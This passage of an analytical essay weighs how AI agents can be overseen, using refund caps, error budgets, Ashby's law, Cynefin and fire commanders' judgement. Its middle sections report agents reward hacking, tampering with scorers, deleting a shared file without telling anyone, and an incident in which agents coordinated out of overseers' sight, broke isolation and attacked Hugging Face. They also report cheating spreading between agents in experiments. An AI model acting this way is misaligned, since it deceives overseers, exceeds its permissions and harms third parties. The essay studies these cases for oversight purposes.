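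Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no checker can examine every combination perfectly. No algorithm can tell, for every possible agent, whether that agent will run a program that does the same thing as a given dangerous program. If the agent has bounded memory and running time, an algorithm can tell in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method stays practical as the cases get larger.

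This result matters less for the refund cap than it may seem. It rules out a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction, but not one that errs only on the side of caution. A payment system can refuse the 51st refund without working out what program the agent is running. The critics' conclusion should therefore have "or" in place of "and". A strict enough limit can prevent every harm of a certain kind if the owner accepts that it will also block many harmless actions.

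Limits can't easily prevent other harms. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, gives an example of innocuous actions with harmful consequences, in which an agent books a hotel and a cab, and the hotel turns out to be in an unsafe neighbourhood late at night. Both bookings are within the agent's permissions, no data leaks, and the cost is normal. Somebody could add a rule about neighbourhoods, but only after thinking of the danger.

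### When totals are predictable

The second premise is that nobody can tell beforehand which actions lead to which outcomes. One objection is that overseers could perhaps manage the total harm without predicting single cases, as insurers do. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn down, but it can estimate how many houses will burn and charge accordingly.

For refunds, this works well. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refund requests a year and wrongly pays 2% of them. The expected number of mistakes is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from 200, is

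√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

In about 95% of years, the total will therefore lie between roughly 172 and 228. The owner can budget for that range without knowing which refunds will be wrong.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes overseeing agents with an error budget, which is the share of decisions an agent may get wrong. If a company requires 98% of decisions to be right, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions may make 200 mistakes. As the agent uses up its budget, the company gives it less autonomy and sends more decisions to people. The company can fix this rule in advance without having to predict any outcomes.

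The calculation depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. If each pair of mistakes has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of requests. Even a correlation of 0.01 multiplies it by about ten here, from 14 to about 141. Agents may well make correlated mistakes, because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. A customer who finds a story that persuades the agent to pay can post it online, where many other customers can copy it.

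One failure can also cause others. Telukunta and colleagues use k for the average number of failures that one failure triggers, and advise keeping it below 1. If k stays constant along the chain, the expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k). That is 10 failures when k is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95, so a small error in estimating k can put the estimated total off by a factor of two. When k reaches 1, the sum grows without limit.

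An insurer also relies on the future resembling the past. The shop's refunds may follow past patterns for years at a time, but its pricing probably doesn't, because rivals learn from each price cut and respond differently to the next one. A November price war is also one large event, so the owner can't average it over 10,000 others. The objection therefore works for large numbers of similar, fairly independent actions, but the second premise still holds for pricing.

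### Can a specification make a complex task complicated?

Another objection is that people can change the kind of task they give the agent. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, made this argument about code review. An executable specification states what software must do, precisely enough for a computer to run it as a test. For example, if a list has ten items, with five to a page and pages numbered from 0, a request for page 1 must return items 6 to 10.

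Zietsman argues that an agent working from a vague prompt fills in the gaps, so people learn what it has done only in hindsight. A specification defines which results are acceptable, and anyone can check the agent's results against it before release. In Cynefin's terms, he says, this replaces enabling constraints with governing constraints and moves the problem from complex to complicated. He adds that AI has made specifications easy enough to write that this could become normal practice.

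He tested part of the argument in three small experiments. Each used five short programs with one deliberate bug apiece. AI models reviewed each program five times without a specification, and he separately ran tests written to catch the bug.

The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Claude found all of them every time, so the specifications added nothing. In the second experiment, the code broke the conventions of a particular trade. The first attempt at this experiment failed because comments in the code stated the conventions, which gave the reviewer a specification. With neutral comments, Claude found three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four out of five runs. It never found the fifth, a method of interpolating interest rates that looks reasonable but isn't the one the bond market uses.

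The third experiment used four models from three families and five more trade conventions. The models found the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. In 20 attempts, none of them noticed that a program broke a medical coding rule about which codes can be the main diagnosis. In a program that calculated reserve fuel, the bug swapped the figures for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped figures were correct, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. The specifications caught every bug in all three experiments.

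That perfect score is weak evidence because whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. Zietsman acknowledges this and notes that no Cynefin practitioners have reviewed his use of the framework. Still, the results show that an AI reviewer can confidently approve code that breaks a rule the reviewer wasn't given.

The medical coding rule was already in published guidelines, and any trained coder could have applied it, so the task was complicated, or even clear, before anyone wrote the test. The test was useful because it gave a known rule to a reviewer that lacked it, but this doesn't show a task moving from complex to complicated.

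Zietsman expects some readers to object that software is never complex, since the same input always gives the same output. He replies that the complexity lies in what users need and in how their requirements will change. But he accepts that a specification can be precise, consistent and wrong about what users need, and that no test will reveal this. So a specification can't settle the part of the task that he considers complex. He also concedes that specifications often can't cover behaviour that depends on the running system, such as what happens when part of a network fails.

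Checks fixed in advance should work well for the shop's database move. The owner can require every order in the old database to appear in the new one with the same total. For pricing, the owner can require the agent to match a rival's price of £38 and test whether it does, but the test won't show what the rival does next.

### Ashby's law and the overseer's range of responses

Critics of fixed oversight often cite the law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. The law comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set it out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). "Variety" is the number of distinguishable states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number, as in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026).

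Suppose eight kinds of trouble can affect the shop, and the owner can only pause the agent or let it run. If the same response to two different troubles always leads to two different results, the owner can't reduce the eight troubles to fewer than 8 ÷ 2 = 4 results. If only one result is acceptable, they need eight responses. With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction, and *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the rule as

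V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of the results, V(D) that of the disturbances and V(R) that of the regulator's responses. K is buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any response, as when the shop's cash reserve covers a bad week.

Responses count only if the regulator would use them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the law to what a system will do, not what it can do. For example, an owner who has 50 possible interventions but is asleep when the trouble starts effectively has none.

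Ashby's law concerns how many responses a regulator needs, not when people must choose them. It seems to support the critics because a complex situation keeps producing new disturbances while a rulebook has a fixed number of responses. But a thermostat follows a rule fixed years ago and still copes with weather nobody forecast, because it measures the temperature and heating reliably warms the room. Pricing is harder because the owner doesn't know whether a cut will raise or lower profits, and having more responses doesn't solve that.

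People can also satisfy the law by reducing the disturbances. Telukunta and colleagues list narrow permissions as a way to do this. So the law supports fixed limits as much as it supports flexible overseers.

Telukunta and colleagues try to turn the law into a test of whether people can oversee a group of agents. Their first inequality is

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H is entropy, a measure of variety that accounts for how likely each state is. H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is the entropy of the oversight system, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty remaining about the agents' behaviour once we know what the oversight system did.

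As printed, this inequality always holds. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which also equals H(O) − H(O | A). Since H(O | A) can't be negative, the right-hand side can't exceed H(O). The inequality holds even if the owner approves everything the agent does, because the owner's behaviour then has no entropy and reveals nothing about the agent, so both sides are zero. We therefore can't use the inequality to tell whether oversight works.

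Their second inequality can fail, so it is more useful:

V_human × G ≥ V_agents

G is the help people get from tools, such as automatic sorting of alerts and summaries of what agents did. The inequality must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. Telukunta and colleagues would forbid a company from deploying agents if the inequality didn't hold.

Probably no one can measure these terms well enough for that. Telukunta and colleagues concede that the entropy of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate precisely, though they consider it measurable in principle. One difficulty is deciding which states to count separately. Prices of £40.00 and £40.01 might be two states or one, and most differences in how an agent words its emails don't need any oversight.

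The required value of G also depends on how V is measured. Suppose people have 10 responses and the agents have 1,000 relevant behaviours. If V is a count, G must be at least 100. If V is a logarithm to base 10, the two values are 1 and 3, so G must be at least 3. Until people agree on what to count and how, the inequality is useful for remembering that oversight has a limited capacity, but a company can't use it to calculate whether deployment is safe.

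*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law more cautiously. It argues that a one-time audit on its own is the wrong kind of oversight for agents that keep producing new behaviour. It describes this as an application of the law, "not an information-theoretic proof", which seems about right.

### How often agents work in complex situations

Examples readily support the third premise, that people give agents work in complex situations. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, where it chose the stock and set the prices. Customers soon discovered they could talk Claude into steep discounts, and the shop lost money. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The agent's own unpredictability explains part of this, but the customers also adapted to the agent, as people do in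 a complex situation.

It is harder to say how much of the harm comes from such situations. Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 documented failures of AI agents and assigned each to the first layer of control that could have stopped it. They assigned 52 to controls on the individual agent, more than they had expected, and only seven to controls on interactions between agents. Interactions played some part in 17 of the failures.

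This counts against the idea that complexity explains most failures so far. Many of the 52 cases involved attacks such as hidden instructions that trick an agent into leaking data, and narrower permissions might have stopped some of them.

These numbers have several weaknesses. AI models did most of the classification, with a researcher settling disagreements. It is easier to see which control would have stopped a failure after it has happened. Few companies run large groups of interacting agents yet, so those groups have had fewer chances to fail. Incident databases also over-represent dramatic events. If pricing agents slowly drifted towards higher prices, probably nobody would report it as an incident.

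### Complexity and the case for fixed rules

Paz applies the same argument to regulation as a whole. He imagines a regulator that classes hiring software as high-risk and requires bias audits. Companies respond by dividing one system into several smaller ones, such as a filter, a ranking tool and a final human review, each of which falls below the threshold. Every component passes its audit, but together they still discriminate, and the human reviewer sees only the candidates the filter let through. Smaller companies that can't afford compliance leave the market. The regulator sees high compliance and concludes that the rules are working.

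The scenario is plausible, but Paz made it up to illustrate a mechanism. He says the pattern recurs in practice but documents no case of it. The regulator could also respond with another fixed rule, such as requiring an audit of the whole hiring process. The companies might find a way around that rule too, but tax authorities still collect taxes even though people find ways around their rules.

Paz's companion paper, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025), uses data on engineering students to argue that dropout emerges from the interaction of curricula, university rules and economic shocks. He says measures that target individual students often have unintended effects. He thinks the lessons carry over to AI because people adapt to the rules in both settings. That is a good reason to look for similar effects in AI regulation, but it doesn't show how large they are, since a company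 that wants to avoid an audit may adapt very differently from a student who wants to graduate.

Paz thinks regulators should treat each rule as a provisional intervention, simulate it beforehand, watch how it affects the whole system, and revise it. He still accepts that audits can improve transparency and accountability.

The main reply is that people can't be held to account under rules that keep changing. *Regulating AI Agents* criticizes the EU's approach, but it also warns that flexible obligations invite different interpretations and complicate enforcement. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* says enforcement needs a measurable legal condition, a record that shows whether the condition holds, and a decision rule that connects the record to an intervention. If a regulator revises the condition after seeing the result, a company can't know beforehand whether it is complying. Similarly,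 an owner who waits until after each price cut to decide what counts as failure can define it so that no cut ever fails.

This reply is strong, but it supports fixing only some things in advance. Accountability requires people to settle who is responsible for an agent, what records it must keep and who pays for the damage, none of which requires a forecast. The shop can promise to refund anyone it charges twice without knowing what will cause the next double charge. A regulator can also revise a rule on dates that everyone knows in advance. Accountability does not require anyone to decide beforehand which price cuts are safe, and a confident decision could even give the owner an excuse when a cut goes wrong.

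Oversight fixed in advance is unreliable when it sorts actions into safe and unsafe by their expected effects, and those effects depend on how people or other agents will react. The critics' conclusion is too broad, though, because such oversight can still work when it limits the possible loss directly, when it manages the total of many similar and fairly independent mistakes, or when someone can write a test for a correct result. On that view, the shop's owner can settle most of the oversight of refunds and the database move beforehand. For prices, they can fix a floor, a ceiling and who is responsible, but they can't draw up a reliable list of safe price changes.

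## When the agent itself is hard to predict

Most of the uncertainty so far has come from outside the agent, from rivals, customers and broken software. But an agent can also surprise its overseer by how it pursues a goal, and a group of agents can do things that none of them did alone. Overseers need to know which kind of surprise they face, because a method that helps with one may be useless for another.

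### Three sources of surprise

Sometimes the agent does what was expected and the surprise comes from the setting. For example, the shop's agent cuts the price of a kettle by 5%, as the owner expected, but the cut starts a price war.

Sometimes the unpredictability comes from how the agent pursues its goal. Suppose the owner tells the agent to reduce the number of open complaints, and it closes all of them without answering any. The customers did nothing unusual, but the agent met the goal in a way the owner never considered.

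Unpredictability can also come from the interaction of several agents, even when each one behaves exactly as it did in testing. Suppose one agent sets the shop's prices and another orders stock. Kettles run low, so the pricing agent raises the price. Sales fall, so the stock agent orders fewer kettles, which keeps stock low and leads the pricing agent to raise the price again.

The owner can often find out where the unpredictability comes from. If the agent does odd things on a frozen copy of the shop, where no customer or rival can react, the problem is its choice of means. If a simple fixed rule produces the same surprises in the live shop, the problem is the setting. If two agents behave well separately but badly together, the problem is their interaction. These sources can overlap, though. The owner would treat rivals' pricing agents as part of the setting, because the owner can't test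 or stop them, while a competition regulator would treat all the agents in the market as one interacting system.

When the surprise comes from the setting, the owner needs limits on the possible loss, and perhaps small trials. More testing of the agent won't help much, because the owner doesn't know what other people will do. Testing helps much more when the surprise comes from the agent's choice of means, since the owner can easily repeat a test before anything is at stake. Removing tools also helps, because it leaves the agent fewer means to choose from. When the surprise comes from interaction between agents, the owner has to test them together, control what they can read from and send to each other, and have somebody watch the whole group, because each agent's log may look normal on its own.

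### Richardson's argument about coding agents

The software architect Chris Richardson thinks the agent's own behaviour is enough to make a task complex. His *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin* (2026) starts with ordinary programming tools, such as languages and databases. These are clear or complicated in Cynefin's terms because they follow stable rules, so a developer can learn them and can usually trace a fault by analysis.

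A coding agent, which writes and changes software, has no such set of rules to learn. Its output depends on how the wording of the request, the model's settings, the tools it calls, the documents it retrieves and the existing code interact. A small change in any of these, or a new version of the model, can change the result disproportionately. The model also samples its text from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different code on different days. Richardson concludes that people can learn what works only by trying it, and that what they learn may not last.

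He thinks this should change how companies govern coding agents. The team that runs a company's development tools often acts as a "policy factory", publishing one correct way of working and measuring compliance. He wants the team to help other teams run safe experiments within guardrails and share the results. He also thinks automated tests and live monitoring should replace written policy as the main means of control.

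Richardson's approach still fixes some oversight in advance, because somebody has to write the automated tests before the agent's code reaches them. He mostly fixes what the code must do rather than how people use the agent. That seems sensible, but his argument depends on agents' results varying a lot, and he gives no measurements of how much they vary.

An agent whose output varies can still have a stable failure rate. If a coding agent breaks something in 3% of tasks month after month, a company can plan for that, just as a shop can budget for mistaken refunds.

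I think the objection defeats the part of Richardson's argument that relies on sampling.

Developers can remove most of the randomness from sampling by making the model always pick its most likely next word. The same request then usually produces the same output, but the output for a reworded request is no easier to predict. His point about context is stronger, because a failure rate stays stable only while the conditions that produce it stay the same.

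### What a measured rate predicts

The best recent figures on how agents choose to carry out tasks come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging each of 20 models' rates over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

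The rates differ enormously:

| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are useful for choosing a model. At these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times in 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. The figures are less useful for separating models with similar scores, because the uncertainty can be large. Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

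An average can also hide where the cheating happens. Over 25 scenarios, a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others has the same 4% average as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A company whose daily work resembles that one scenario would see the first model cheat far more than 4% of the time.

A cheating rate also doesn't cover every unwelcome way an agent might carry out a task. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, the usual technical name for this kind of cheating, compared with 43.4% as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions. It rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. These are not failure rates, because nobody has verified the complaints and people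 rarely post about an agent that did its job. But they do suggest that a model with a low cheating score could still cause plenty of trouble.

It is also unclear how well a rate measured on small tasks predicts the rate on important ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small tasks points to worse behaviour on important ones. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This supports a link between the two, but we can't use it to convert a 4% rate on routine tasks into a rate for bank transfers, for example.

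The measured rate depends on what the detector catches. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, says its figures show what its current tool detects and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

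### How easily the rate moves

The rate at which agents cheat can change with their instructions, which makes it a less reliable basis for planning. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary instructions, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

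That is a big improvement for a few sentences. But four of the models cheated more after a warning, and eight still passed some exercises by cheating even under the strictest wording. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. An overseer who knew only the first rate could probably have guessed that the average would fall, but not which models would get worse or that the cheating would take a different form.

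The task matters at least as much, so no single percentage describes how often a model like Claude Opus 4.6 cheats. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluator METR that this model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.

So the objection to Richardson holds as long as the model, the instructions, the tools and the kind of task stay the same. Companies often change all of these, and a developer may replace the model without asking them. The shop's owner can still rely on measured rates if they are measured again after each change, using the shop's own tasks rather than a general benchmark. This leads to much the same practice Richardson recommends, but it treats the agent's behaviour as something people can analyse, at least for a while.

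### The break-in at Hugging Face

A rate measured on single agents applies to many agents only if they act separately. In July 2026 OpenAI assumed that they would and was badly wrong. It had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to find out what its models could do. It expected each agent to work without contact with the others or the internet.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

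The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to the exercises. METR found that they already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer in use made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. Even an overseer who expected agents to do anything that raised their scores would not have predicted the attack without knowing about this mistaken belief.

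The evidence about motive has limits. METR inferred the agents' motives from their written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse them. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to find solutions online. Each explanation could be right for different agents or different days.

The agents' decisions to join the attack were far from independent. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before it began, more than 90% took part, although their reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that paused over an unauthorised step until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. An error budget that assumed agents make mistakes independently would have been useless here.

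OpenAI's staff had some warning. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and the exercises resumed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its agents' role about a week after the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover its agents' role the next day.

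OpenAI could probably have predicted some of this. METR notes that a service the agents shared was not designed to keep its users apart. An engineer could have found this out beforehand, so in Cynefin's terms it was a complicated problem that nobody analysed well enough. It is much harder to see how anyone could have forecast that hundreds of agents would divide up the work, or that they would choose Hugging Face. Better isolation would have prevented the attack without any such forecast, which is another reason to rely more on limits than on predictions.

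But OpenAI had set limits, and believed they were working. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) cites Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, who thinks OpenAI judged the model's intent once, at the start, and relied on that judgement. Alabi argues that each time an agent gains a new capability during a long task, people should reassess the task and decide whether it should continue. That seems right, though it would have worked here only if somebody had noticed the new capability in time.

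The incident is also an extreme case. OpenAI ran the exercises with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and an internal research model drove most of the activity. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from those 198. A shop's agents would rarely face such conditions, although an impossible sales target might create similar ones.

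### Experiments on groups of agents

One incident can't show whether agents change each other's behaviour or whether similar agents react alike to similar tasks, but experiments can. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade the trick needed to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

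OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between working alone and working in a team comes from the instructions. The team instructions included a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents (44%) to cheat, with no teammate's work in view. In a later experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. An overseer who had tested the agent alone with slightly different instructions would not have foreseen the large effect of either the wording or the example.

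If a company runs 20 such agents and relies on the 7% rate, it would expect one or two to cheat. But if one cheats and the other 19 see its cheat marked as accepted, Vaid's figure implies that about 18 of them will cheat too.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated, even though what they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. This suggests that overseers should remove rejected work from the shared record, not just reject it. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after a second. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning.

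In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages won't transfer directly to a shop. The results are still strong evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave together.

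Markets offer a different kind of test, because economists know what a competitive market should produce. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with AI agents in place of people. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, and each agent knew only its own price limit. If the market worked perfectly, each round would produce six trades at $2.00. The researchers tested three models, running the five-round experiment ten times with each.

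None of the markets settled fully at that point. With the smaller of two OpenAI models, the market captured 91% of the possible gains from trade by the last round. With the larger model, it captured 67%, up from only 36% in the round before. The larger model's agents kept changing their offers by a cent at a time and often failed to close a deal. In the final round, prices differed from $2.00 by about 12% with the smaller model and 16% with the larger, compared with 3.5% among Smith's human traders.

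In other simulations, agents have pushed prices up together. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three pricing agents that could message each other. One would try a higher price and the others would follow, although nobody had told them to cooperate. But as Struski and colleagues point out, high prices are weaker evidence of collusion if AI agents don't reliably reach competitive prices anyway.

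The shop's owner couldn't settle the matter from the shop's own logs. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) argues that no single firm's records can show whether agents across a market are colluding or failing together. Someone with access to many firms' records, such as a regulator, would have to examine them. The paper also notes that most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### Do more capable models become easier to predict?

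Gray Swan's figures give some reason to think so. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats in 4.1% of runs, down from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. The Gemini 4 models cheat in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash may be a poor comparison if Google built it mainly for speed. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its behavior in that situation was highly predictable.

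These improvements may come more from training than from capability. The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests the developer's methods matter a lot. The ranking can also change with the setting. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

There is also evidence on the other side. OpenAI says the cheats it observes have become more complex as its models have become more capable. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may find cheats that are more damaging and harder to detect. In the simulated market, the larger OpenAI model strayed further from the expected result than the smaller one, but this is only a hint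 because Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of size.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A low cheating rate makes it easier to predict whether an agent will cheat on the next task, but not what it will do if it cheats. It also gives overseers fewer examples to learn from. If runs are independent, overseers need four runs for at least a 95% chance of seeing a cheat from a model that cheats 62.8% of the time, and about 373 runs for a model that cheats 0.8% of the time. The cheats that do appear may also be the ones that training and testing failed to catch.

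More capable models therefore seem to be getting easier to predict on routine tasks, but their rare failures may be getting harder to foresee. The shop's owner should probably choose the model with the lowest rate and still keep the refund cap.

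## Expert judgement and when it can be trusted

If nobody can write reliable rules for a situation beforehand, an alternative is to put an experienced person in charge and trust their judgement, as fire departments do at every serious fire. The shop's owner, who can't list which price changes are safe, might hire an overseer who has watched agents for years and can tell when one is going wrong. Whether that would help depends on how experts acquire their judgement and whether people who oversee agents get the chance to acquire it.

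### Deciding without comparing options

Standard theories of decision-making have people list their options, score each one against several criteria and choose the best. A fire commander rarely has time for that. Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes what commanders do instead. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, built it from interviews that they first reported in 1986. A decision goes roughly like this:

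1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and recognises a familiar type of fire. The type is a blend of many past fires, and the commander seldom thinks of any particular one.
2. Recognising the type brings to mind a usual action and an expectation of what should happen next.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action in this particular place.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it almost works, they adapt it. If it fails, they turn to the next most usual action and imagine that.
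5. If events don't match the expectation, the commander reconsiders what type of fire it is.

The most critical claim in *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, a page on Klein's website, is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. The skill therefore lies mostly in reading the situation rather than in choosing between options.

One commander in the study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a sign. He first thought of the usual rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. A standard rescue strap had the same problem. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from the back, and called for one. He did all this in less than a minute, without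 comparing one device with another.

The belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists. The model describes how experts quickly find an action that seems good enough, which may not be the best one available.

Experts can also recognise that something is wrong without knowing what it is. Another officer was spraying water on what looked like the source of a house fire, but the water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot and oddly quiet. He ordered his crew out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit any fire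 he knew. This ability would be very useful to an overseer, since it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular failure.

### What the fire commanders' interviews show

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience and at least 12 years each. Each officer described at least one incident that was unusual or challenging to command. The interviewers then went back through each incident to find decision points, moments when the officer could have done something else. They collected 32 incidents and 156 decision points.

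The researchers had expected commanders to compare just two options, and thought this a radical idea. It turned out to be too cautious:

| How the commander decided | Decision points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and took the usual action | 127 | 81% |
| Compared options | 18 | 12% |
| Invented a new option | 11 | 7% |

Commanders made about 78% of the decisions in under a minute.

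The 81% figure depends on what counts as a decision. The officers rarely felt they had decided anything. When an officer couldn't name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested something themselves. A moment could therefore count as a decision even if the officer had never considered an alternative. The officers had picked challenging incidents, but the researchers say many of the decisions within them were routine. So the result shows that commanders compare options in few of the moments when they could, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when a choice is hard.

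Interviews after the event are good for finding out which cues experts notice, because an officer can describe the smoke and the heat in detail. They are poor evidence of how experts get from those cues to an action, because people can't observe much of that process in themselves and may tidy the story as they remember it. Eleven of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years before the interviews. To avoid leading the officers towards the theory they themselves held, the researchers first asked for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for other explanations only when they found none.

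Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether two people would code the same interview in the same way, because coding one incident took three to seven hours. They also did not score whether the commanders' decisions were correct. The study therefore shows how respected commanders believe they decide, but it is not evidence that they decide well. Klein and colleagues present the interviews as a source of hypotheses and not as firm evidence for the model.

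### Regular cues and practice with feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was more sceptical of expert judgement than Klein. As a young man, he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he continued to feel certain about them. He spent much of his career documenting such errors, and then worked with Klein for several years to identify where they disagreed.

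In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein found that they disagreed less than they had expected. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The setting must contain cues that have a stable relationship with what happens later, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could spot a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and found cues that the medical literature hadn't yet described, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's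 price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasters fail it too, and in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

A cue can be regular even if it only makes an outcome more likely. A good poker player loses many hands after betting correctly, but correct bets make money over thousands of hands.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave patients the disease and their illness seemed to confirm his skill.

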